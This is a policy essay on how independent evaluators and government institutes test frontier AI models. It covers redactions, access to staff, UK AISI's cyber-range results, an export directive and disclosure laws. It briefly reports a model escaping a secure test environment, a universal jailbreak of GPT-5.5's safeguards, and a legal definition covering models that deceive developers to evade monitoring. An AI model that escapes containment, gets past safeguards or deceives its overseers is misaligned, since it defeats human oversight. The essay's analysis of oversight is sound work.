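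The access reviewers get can also differ from what was agreed. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was planned for two days at OpenAI but grew to six days over three visits. The investigators noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If their agreement had fixed the length of the work in advance, they might have written the report without those transcripts.

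### The fear of leaks

Developers worry that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. According to Reuters' sources, the companies discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators and barring them from working at another company at the same time.

Both measures would have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to criticise a manager while a colleague sits in on the interview. On 14 October, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews, which an observer would rule out. A strict ban on evaluators working for two companies would force developers to compete for a handful of evaluators, and would end comparisons like METR's pilot across four developers. METR later made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such ban covers the whole organisation, though one could still apply to individual staff.

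METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits material to a small group within METR. The fear of leaks is still reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is a more attractive target than one that holds only one developer's.

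### The dismissals at OpenAI

The clearest dispute about access to staff concerns the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak blamed the dismissals on their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI blamed breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

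Balesni wrote that former colleagues were confused about what to believe and feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He worried that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". OpenAI disputed this description, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced the contracts the following month.

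It is unclear from the public record who is right. The two accounts may describe the same events, because an employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has both broken a rule on sensitive information and communicated with an evaluator. Whether the dismissal is fair would depend on what the employee shared, what the rule allowed, and whether the company punishes similar breaches that don't involve evaluators. OpenAI has not published those details.

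The November terms are clearer but still restrictive. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That employee therefore couldn't report a problem that management had ignored without management finding out. The open letter that evaluators published in September, which Hinton and more than 200 other researchers have signed, asks for protection from retaliation. An approved list protects the employees on it but does little for others.

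Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer at the invented developer told Apollo that managers knew about the 60 crashed attempts before release, Apollo would have to find the crash reports itself or ask the company to confirm the story. If the company declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

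This rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in a published report can do lasting damage. But a request for confirmation may reveal who talked, particularly if only three or four people knew about the crashes. A reviewer could reduce that risk by asking for all the crash reports from a given month, without mentioning the conversation.

### What may the reviewer publish?

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As of 5 October, several weeks after their public pledges, the companies still wanted strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

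Both companies objected to the description. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It told Reuters that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

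The companies' replies don't really contradict the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a right to redact confidential information can give a company a lot of control if it decides what is confidential. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the positions on particular dates, so those are harder to check.

Anthropic's announcement, a few days after the Reuters report, broadly matched its earlier reply. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that evaluators in the top two of the company's three tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval. Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control" therefore holds for METR, apart from the redactions, but not for every outside reviewer.

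SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has more reason for caution here than anywhere else, because a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. That is a reason to remove dangerous details, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs to approve a conclusion such as "the tests do not support the rating". Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio wider publication rights after this review.

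A developer can also influence a report by commenting on drafts. Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from these changes and the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Developers' comments often correct real mistakes, but their influence is hard for readers to judge because softened wording isn't marked in the text the way a redaction is. Reviewers could publish the developer's comments with the report, or at least list the changes they made in response.

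In its four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which non-public facts could appear in a public version, and then wrote that version itself. This let each company protect its confidential information without controlling the wording of the whole report.

Redaction rules matter most when a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI agreed with Apollo that it would not request a redaction just because a finding was unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence behind that finding. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that material the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge risk. If OpenAI removed such material, Apollo might have to publish a serious criticism with little evidence to support it, and OpenAI could reply that the criticism was unproven.

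The right to describe a redaction matters almost as much as the right to publish. A reader who knows that evidence is missing, and that the reviewer thinks it mattered, can treat the conclusion with suitable caution. If the reviewer can't mention the gap, the report looks complete, and officials can't tell what the developer left out, just as in a private briefing. OpenAI's stated standard practice allows an evaluator to disclose that major redactions exist. Anthropic goes further by letting METR argue in public that a particular redaction was unjustified, as long as METR doesn't reveal the redacted material.

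### How to judge a redaction

METR has asked the same four questions about redactions in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports:

- Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much of it?
- Justification: does METR agree with the reasons that the company gave in public?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
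- Materiality: do the redactions bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

In its first such review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, was also reassuring. It examined five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should have included "operational security". It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

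The acceleration assessment that METR published on 5 November does much worse on these questions, which need a small adjustment because Anthropic redacted METR's report instead of its own.

| Question | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Justification | Mostly intellectual property; METR broadly agreed | Commercial secrets, and the risk of helping other developers go faster |
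| Balance | Publication would have told readers little more about the risk | Readers must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal |
| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk |

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement carried in full by ETV Bharat, that METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions and that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions. According to thezvi, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, meaning shortages or technical limits that might slow progress. Anthropic's reasons for the redactions are stronger than a general appeal to secrecy, because a rival would learn a lot from an account of which obstacles Anthropic had overcome and how. But the same analysis would help the public judge whether the acceleration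 is likely to continue.

On balance, the redactions are hard to justify because the missing evidence concerns a threshold that Anthropic set for itself and that its extra security and monitoring depend on. Anthropic could show the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up to a second evaluator, or to government testers with security clearances, while keeping it unpublished. These reviewers could then state publicly whether they found the estimate reasonable, without revealing anything to competitors.

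METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that METR's findings depended on them, and it used that right fully. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR explains that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. It says the report addresses every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in its table of evidence or in other explanations. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing.

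The assessment began before the embedded programme, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's October terms allow narrower redactions, but it is unclear whether they would have protected the missing evidence. CNA described the permitted redactions as covering areas "such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Records of how fast training is improving don't obviously belong in any of those categories, but "such as" leaves room for others. METR's next report on Anthropic should make this clearer, particularly if it covers the same subject.

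The four questions also apply only to what a company removes from a report. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR things that never appeared in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included them. The same was true of some private evidence in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If the invented developer never mentioned its 60 crashed attempts, its report would need no redactions and would pass all of METR's questions. A reviewer who found the crashes would need a contract that let it publish omitted facts under the same limits as redacted ones.

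## How do governments test the models themselves?

A government can avoid some of these problems by testing a model itself. Its staff choose the tasks, write their own conclusions, and can draw on intelligence about real attackers that few private reviewers would see. But before release the developer controls every copy of the model, so even a government usually tests on terms the developer has accepted. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI both test models under such terms.

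### How a test runs

UK AISI described its testing procedure before February 2025. Some details have probably changed since, but its tests in 2026 followed the same outline.

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the developer and the government institute. The developer wants its unreleased product kept confidential, and the institute wants some secrecy too, including a guarantee that the developer won't log the institute's tests, so that the questions can't end up in training data.

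Before the model arrives, staff then write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the human or machine results they will compare it with. They also draft the report, and research directors and outside advisers comment on the plan. UK AISI calls this preregistration. It leaves testers less room to pick whichever scoring rule gives a convenient answer. They leave the final prompts and tool settings open because they have to adapt these to the new model.

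Next the developer supplies the model. UK AISI asks for the version customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Testers use the first to study the safeguards and the second to measure what the model can do. They also want to switch safeguards on and off, retrain the model, talk to the company's engineers and see its internal results. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both AISI and CAISI a "representative launch checkpoint" and another that refused fewer requests. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one stage of its training.) A representative checkpoint may differ slightly from the released model. SecureBio found such differences in the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints it tested for biological risks, and planned to repeat its tests.

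How long the testing takes depends on how much the testers find. UK AISI described three tiers, which it was still developing.

| Tier | What staff do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Better elicitation, new attack strategies, some work by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attacks on the model; sometimes trials with human volunteers | Several weeks |

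The trials in the top tier compare people who use the model with people who use existing tools, such as internet search. Staff move up a tier only when results from the tier below are worrying or surprising. This saves effort, but a weak first-tier test can end the inquiry too early. If light tests raised a concern about 70 of 100 dangerous models, even a perfect heavier test would catch only those 70, because nobody would run it on the other 30. UK AISI acknowledged that it didn't yet know how often light tests would miss a danger that heavier ones would find.

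A company that is about to launch may not want to wait several weeks. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI released the model later that month. UK AISI considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the company would release. That gives testers more time, but somebody has to decide how similar the two versions must be.

During the work, the institute uses code names for each developer and each exercise, and only named people can see the material. It then reports to the developer before release. The developer needs enough detail to fix a fault, but the institute tries not to reveal its full methods.

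The developer then decides what to do. UK AISI wrote that the science was not mature enough for it to certify a model as safe, so a company can't fairly present a completed test as official approval. The institute may later publish the results itself, or they may appear only in the developer's system card.

### What AISI found about Claude Mythos Preview

*When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) lists several of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking. The company said the model had found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and all browsers, and that it could reason through weaknesses in different parts of a program. Anthropic also said that when it asked the model to try to escape from a secure environment in a test, the model got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him.

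*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests that AISI ran itself. On AISI's expert-level flag-finding tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time. These tasks measure one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves many steps on several machines.

The institute therefore also used The Last Ones, a "cyber range", or simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first looking around to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps shows partial progress, which counting only completed attacks would miss.

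Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and published its test results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The table includes GPT-5.5 for comparison.

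| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's system card | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, in AISI's later update | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

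Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With 3 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. If both versions of Mythos had a true rate of 45 percent, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The successes on Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, make the evidence much stronger. The two different figures for GPT-5.5 could also be due to chance, or to a change in the version or the set-up.

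AISI, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, found that Mythos was a clear step up from earlier models and could carry out a long attack with no human help between steps. This confirmed an important part of what Anthropic had said.

The results did not confirm the claim about operating systems and browsers. OpenAI describes AISI's ranges as containing common weaknesses such as unpatched software, badly configured machines and reused passwords. A model can exploit all of these without being able to find an unknown flaw in a well-tested browser. The companies that make the software are best placed to check the claim, because they can examine each reported flaw.

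AISI's tests also made the attacker's job easier than usual. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. But the tests may also have understated the danger, because performance was still rising when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

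According to Epoch AI, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but not AISI's measurements. OpenAI had put safeguards on GPT-5.5, and attackers may need time to learn what a new model can do.

### When models outgrow the test

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks, measured in expert working time, that the best models can complete with an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

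The test was almost too easy to measure the two models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Each task had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what AISI allows on its cyber ranges. AISI keeps the limit low to compare models over time. Without the limit, the success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a figure.

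AISI's trend shows how fast models are improving, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the maximum ability of current models. Two models that both complete an undefended range could perform very differently against a real security team. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges, which should show more clearly whether a model can attack a protected network.

### The unverified repair to GPT-5.5

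After six hours, AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a general way past the model's safeguards against use for hacking. According to OpenAI, it worked on every malicious request the company had supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model used tools. The result covers only the kinds of misuse that OpenAI had thought to include.

AISI could not verify OpenAI's repair because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway.

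OpenAI's other evidence that the repair worked came from its own outside testers. OpenAI says their campaigns showed that later configurations better resisted previously observed strategies. This evidence is useful, but AISI's jailbreak came from separate work, and blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding a new one. A stronger check would have given AISI's experts at least six more hours with the final version to look for another jailbreak.

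Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the configuration fault was deliberate, but OpenAI supplied the faulty version, and AISI had no power to delay the launch until it could finish testing. Transformer argued that such tests are of limited use if testers can't verify that a model is safe to release and companies don't have to listen to them. It also acknowledged that GPT-5.5 had other protections, such as monitoring and account bans, and might be safe to release. The test was still useful because OpenAI learned about a serious weakness before its customers did.

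### What CAISI does, and what it publishes

CAISI's voluntary testing of GPT-5.5 covered both biology and hacking, and OpenAI's system card gives a short account of it.

For biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the government to test whether the model could give experts technical help in hypothetical national security scenarios. The tests did not indicate a broad increase in dangerous biological abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. OpenAI published no scores and did not describe the scenarios, which may be sensible given the subject.

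OpenAI already treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which it applies special safeguards, so a finding of no broad increase over GPT-5 doesn't mean that the model's abilities are low. The model could still have improved in one narrow area.

CAISI's leadership was unsettled during this work. Transformer reported in April 2026 that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the center, then changed its mind as he was starting the job. The post reportedly went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The change shows that the center's director depends on the approval of political appointees, though not that anyone altered a test result. OpenAI's short summary of the GPT-5.5 tests gives outsiders little evidence for judging whether politics affected the center's work.

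### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that moved the most important part of government testing to a different agency. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and must consult several officials listed in the order. None of them is from the Commerce Department, although Commerce has a consulting role in the programme as a whole.

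The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The order provides for protection of the company's secrets, including rules on how officials may use the model and what they may disclose.

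Thirty days would be enough for most of the tests in UK AISI's tiers, but it is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or government clearance before release.

That limit was politically important. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. After the signing, the White House posted that it was not conducting AI model oversight, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

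Keeping the tests classified protects the questions and lets the NSA include methods that it knows real attackers use. But outsiders can't check whether the tests are sound or the threshold is sensible. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to publish anything. An independent expert with a security clearance could review the tests and publish an opinion on their quality without describing the questions.

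### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government took much stronger action against Anthropic. The company had released two successors to Mythos Preview on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations, including about 150 new ones in 15 countries. Fable 5, the public version, passed dangerous requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Forrest writes that it was hard to tell which users were foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After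 Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic turned both models off for all customers.

The government gave little public evidence for the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the letter when it sent it. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Forrest cited news reports that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards.

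This explanation is plausible, since AISI had needed only six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. A similar weakness in Fable 5 might have given the public abilities that Anthropic had meant to keep for selected partners. But the reported weakness doesn't fully explain the directive. American criminals could exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as foreign criminals could, yet the letter on its face did not restrict Americans' access. It is also unclear why Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have helped repair the safeguard, had to lose access. Officials may have had other evidence that they could not disclose.

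The department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It had already allowed release to specific trusted partners. An independent test could have shown whether Anthropic had fixed a fault or the original concern had been exaggerated. Without one, the public could not tell whether the government had removed a real danger or disrupted Anthropic's customers for little reason.

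### The request about GPT-5.6

Later in June, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

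The Information reported that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He also wrote that OpenAI had told officials it did not want to release models this way in the long term.

This was a request, which fits the executive order's ban on mandatory clearance. But the Commerce Department had just forced one of OpenAI's competitors to withdraw two products, so OpenAI would have taken an obvious risk by refusing.

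A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had seen a preview of what the model could do, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios cited no published test result. Officials could have made "Mythos-like" easy to check by saying what it meant, for example by reporting how often GPT-5.6 completed AISI's 32-step attack.

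OpenAI's own test results were more reassuring than the government's but did not contradict them. In the system card for the preview, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was a meaningful step up in hacking but did not reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest level. In the later card, OpenAI said the two stronger versions could find vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without help. AISI had not shown that Mythos Preview could do that either, so a model could be "Mythos-like" and still fall below "Critical".

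The table compares the public evidence behind these decisions with AISI's test of GPT-5.5.

| Model | Government action | Reason known to the public | Published government test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI reported a weakness to OpenAI | A general way past the safeguards | A summary of AISI's findings |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce required export licences | National security; press reports of a way past the safeguards | None cited |
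| GPT-5.6 | The White House asked for a limited release | "Mythos-like" capability, from an unnamed source | None cited |

AISI had a specific finding but could only advise. The American officials could restrict a product or put heavy pressure on a company, but they published no finding that others could examine. They may well have had good evidence. Even a short public summary of the version tested and the kind of failure would have let outsiders compare the three cases and ask why similar problems had such different consequences.

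### Would more power make the tests better?

Letting a testing institute block a release until it has finished its work would have solved the problem with GPT-5.5's configuration fault, but it could also discourage companies from cooperating. A developer that volunteers a version without safeguards and lets its engineers speak openly might do neither if the institute could stop its launch. The law would then have to guarantee the access that companies now give by choice, as the EU has begun to do with its power to evaluate models.

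A smaller change would leave the decision with the company but make it harder to ignore an unfinished test. The agreement could require the company to supply a working copy of the final version and allow a fixed number of days for a retest. If the company released the model early, the institute could say so publicly that day. Customers and legislators would then know that nobody outside the company's own programme had checked the repair.

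Political control is a problem with any of these powers. The Commerce Department oversees CAISI and sent the directive to Anthropic, and its secretary discussed GPT-5.6's release directly with Altman. A tester whose result contradicted the secretary would be in an awkward position. Preregistration helps a little, because an institute can less easily soften a conclusion once it has written down what result would be worrying. It helps much more if someone outside the department has a copy of the plan.

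### Tests by more than one country

Joint testing could offer another protection, since it is harder for one government to suppress or distort a finding that another also has. By early 2025, UK AISI had signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and begun joint tests. Both institutes later tested GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI reported their work as separate exercises.

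Their findings on hacking show why a closer comparison would be useful. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but its experts saw only a "marginal" improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly. AISI's results suggest a larger change. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 percent of expert-level tasks when given five attempts at each, compared with 71.4 percent for GPT-5.4. It also completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, which neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had managed.

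Some of that difference could be luck. The margins of error were about 13 points for GPT-5.5's score and 20 for GPT-5.4's, so the ranges overlap. A model that completes the 32-step attack in 10 percent of attempts on average would fail ten attempts in a row about 35 percent of the time. But the institutes may also have measured different things. An expert who already knows how to attack a system may gain little from a slightly better assistant, while the same improvement lets the model finish a long attack that it used to get only halfway through. The institutes could check this by giving CAISI's experts some of AISI's tasks and comparing the transcripts.

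## What can the law make developers show?

UK AISI has no legal right to test any particular model, so it can test one only if the developer agrees. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, the Foreign Office said AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Both statements can be true, since AISI can test some of these models without testing all of them.

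The European Union and several American states have begun to replace developers' goodwill with legal duties, though most of these duties are weaker than a right to test.

### Disclosure, audits and outside testing

A duty to disclose a result is different from a duty to have compliance audited or a duty to let someone else test the model, though people often confuse them. The difference matters for the invented developer from the first section, whose model found the flag in 38 percent of attempts, below the developer's threshold of 50 percent. Sixty attempts had ended in a crash.

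The developer can comply with a disclosure law by reporting a score of 38 percent, which is below its threshold. The statement is accurate, but the official who reads it learns nothing about the crashes.

In a legally required compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer followed the law or its own safety framework. The auditor has no reason to read the test transcripts unless the audit also covers the quality of the test.

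If the law requires a developer to allow outside testing, the tester gets a working copy of the model. The tester might find that the model can do more than the developer reported, but won't necessarily see the developer's records.

| Duty | Main laws that impose it |
|---|---|
| Disclose a result | EU AI Act; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
| Have compliance audited | Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 |
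| Let someone else test the model | EU AI Act, if the European Commission asks |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials the widest powers. Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, try to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

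These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers had two more years to bring models already on the market into compliance. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, so it could not send binding requests before then.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. For the invented test, that could include all 500 transcripts. A provider that refuses, or supplies incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

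Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it has received is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model through the developer's usual interface or by other means, including source code. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine. Unlike AISI, the AI Office therefore doesn't need the developer's consent.

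These demands can cover trade secrets, but Article 78 obliges officials to keep them confidential, to ask only for what they strictly need, and to protect what they receive. The public may learn little from a request, even if it uncovers a serious problem.

The Commission's Code of Practice adds detail for companies that sign it. By the time they release a model, signatories must normally give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

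Five samples would be a modest check on the invented test. With 60 crashes among 500 attempts, they would include at least one crash about 47 percent of the time. The right to ask for more samples matters most when the first five look normal, because without it, a company that has reported a reassuring score would have a roughly even chance of unintentionally hiding the problem.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company still chooses the evaluator. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance another way.

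### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

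Some information goes only to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Large developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES within 15 days. The public can't obtain these filings through a records request.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's computers that injured nobody might not qualify.

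SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can demand it later. But the rule doesn't help an investigator find facts that were never in the document, such as the hypothetical developer's crashes.

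SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might help. If the developer's managers knew that the crashes could have kept the score below the threshold, publishing the 38 percent without mentioning the crashes would probably be misleading. If nobody had noticed the crashes, the developer could argue that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under the law. The law therefore gives a careless developer more protection than a dishonest one, even though their reports would mislead readers equally.

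Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under half an hour. The threat of bad publicity, or of a lawsuit under another law, probably deters developers more.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

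Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits will reveal more if auditors check the quality of the framework and the tests as well as compliance.

Two California bills from 2025 concern the reviewers. SB 813, as first introduced, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither version would require a developer to hire an auditor or disclose test results to anyone.

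### The White House Accord and the federal bills

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Accord includes an audit that California's and New York's disclosure laws do not require, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

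| Instrument | Who receives the information | Outside check | What stays confidential | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office or its experts may test the model | Trade secrets and other protected material | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | The public; Cal OES | None required | Redacted passages; filings to Cal OES | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
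| RAISE Act (New York) | The public; the Department of Financial Services | None required | Redacted passages | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The company's board and its auditor | An outside auditor | No legal rule | None | September 2026 |

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a developer that advertises an audit it never had could face a lawsuit. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to promise less.

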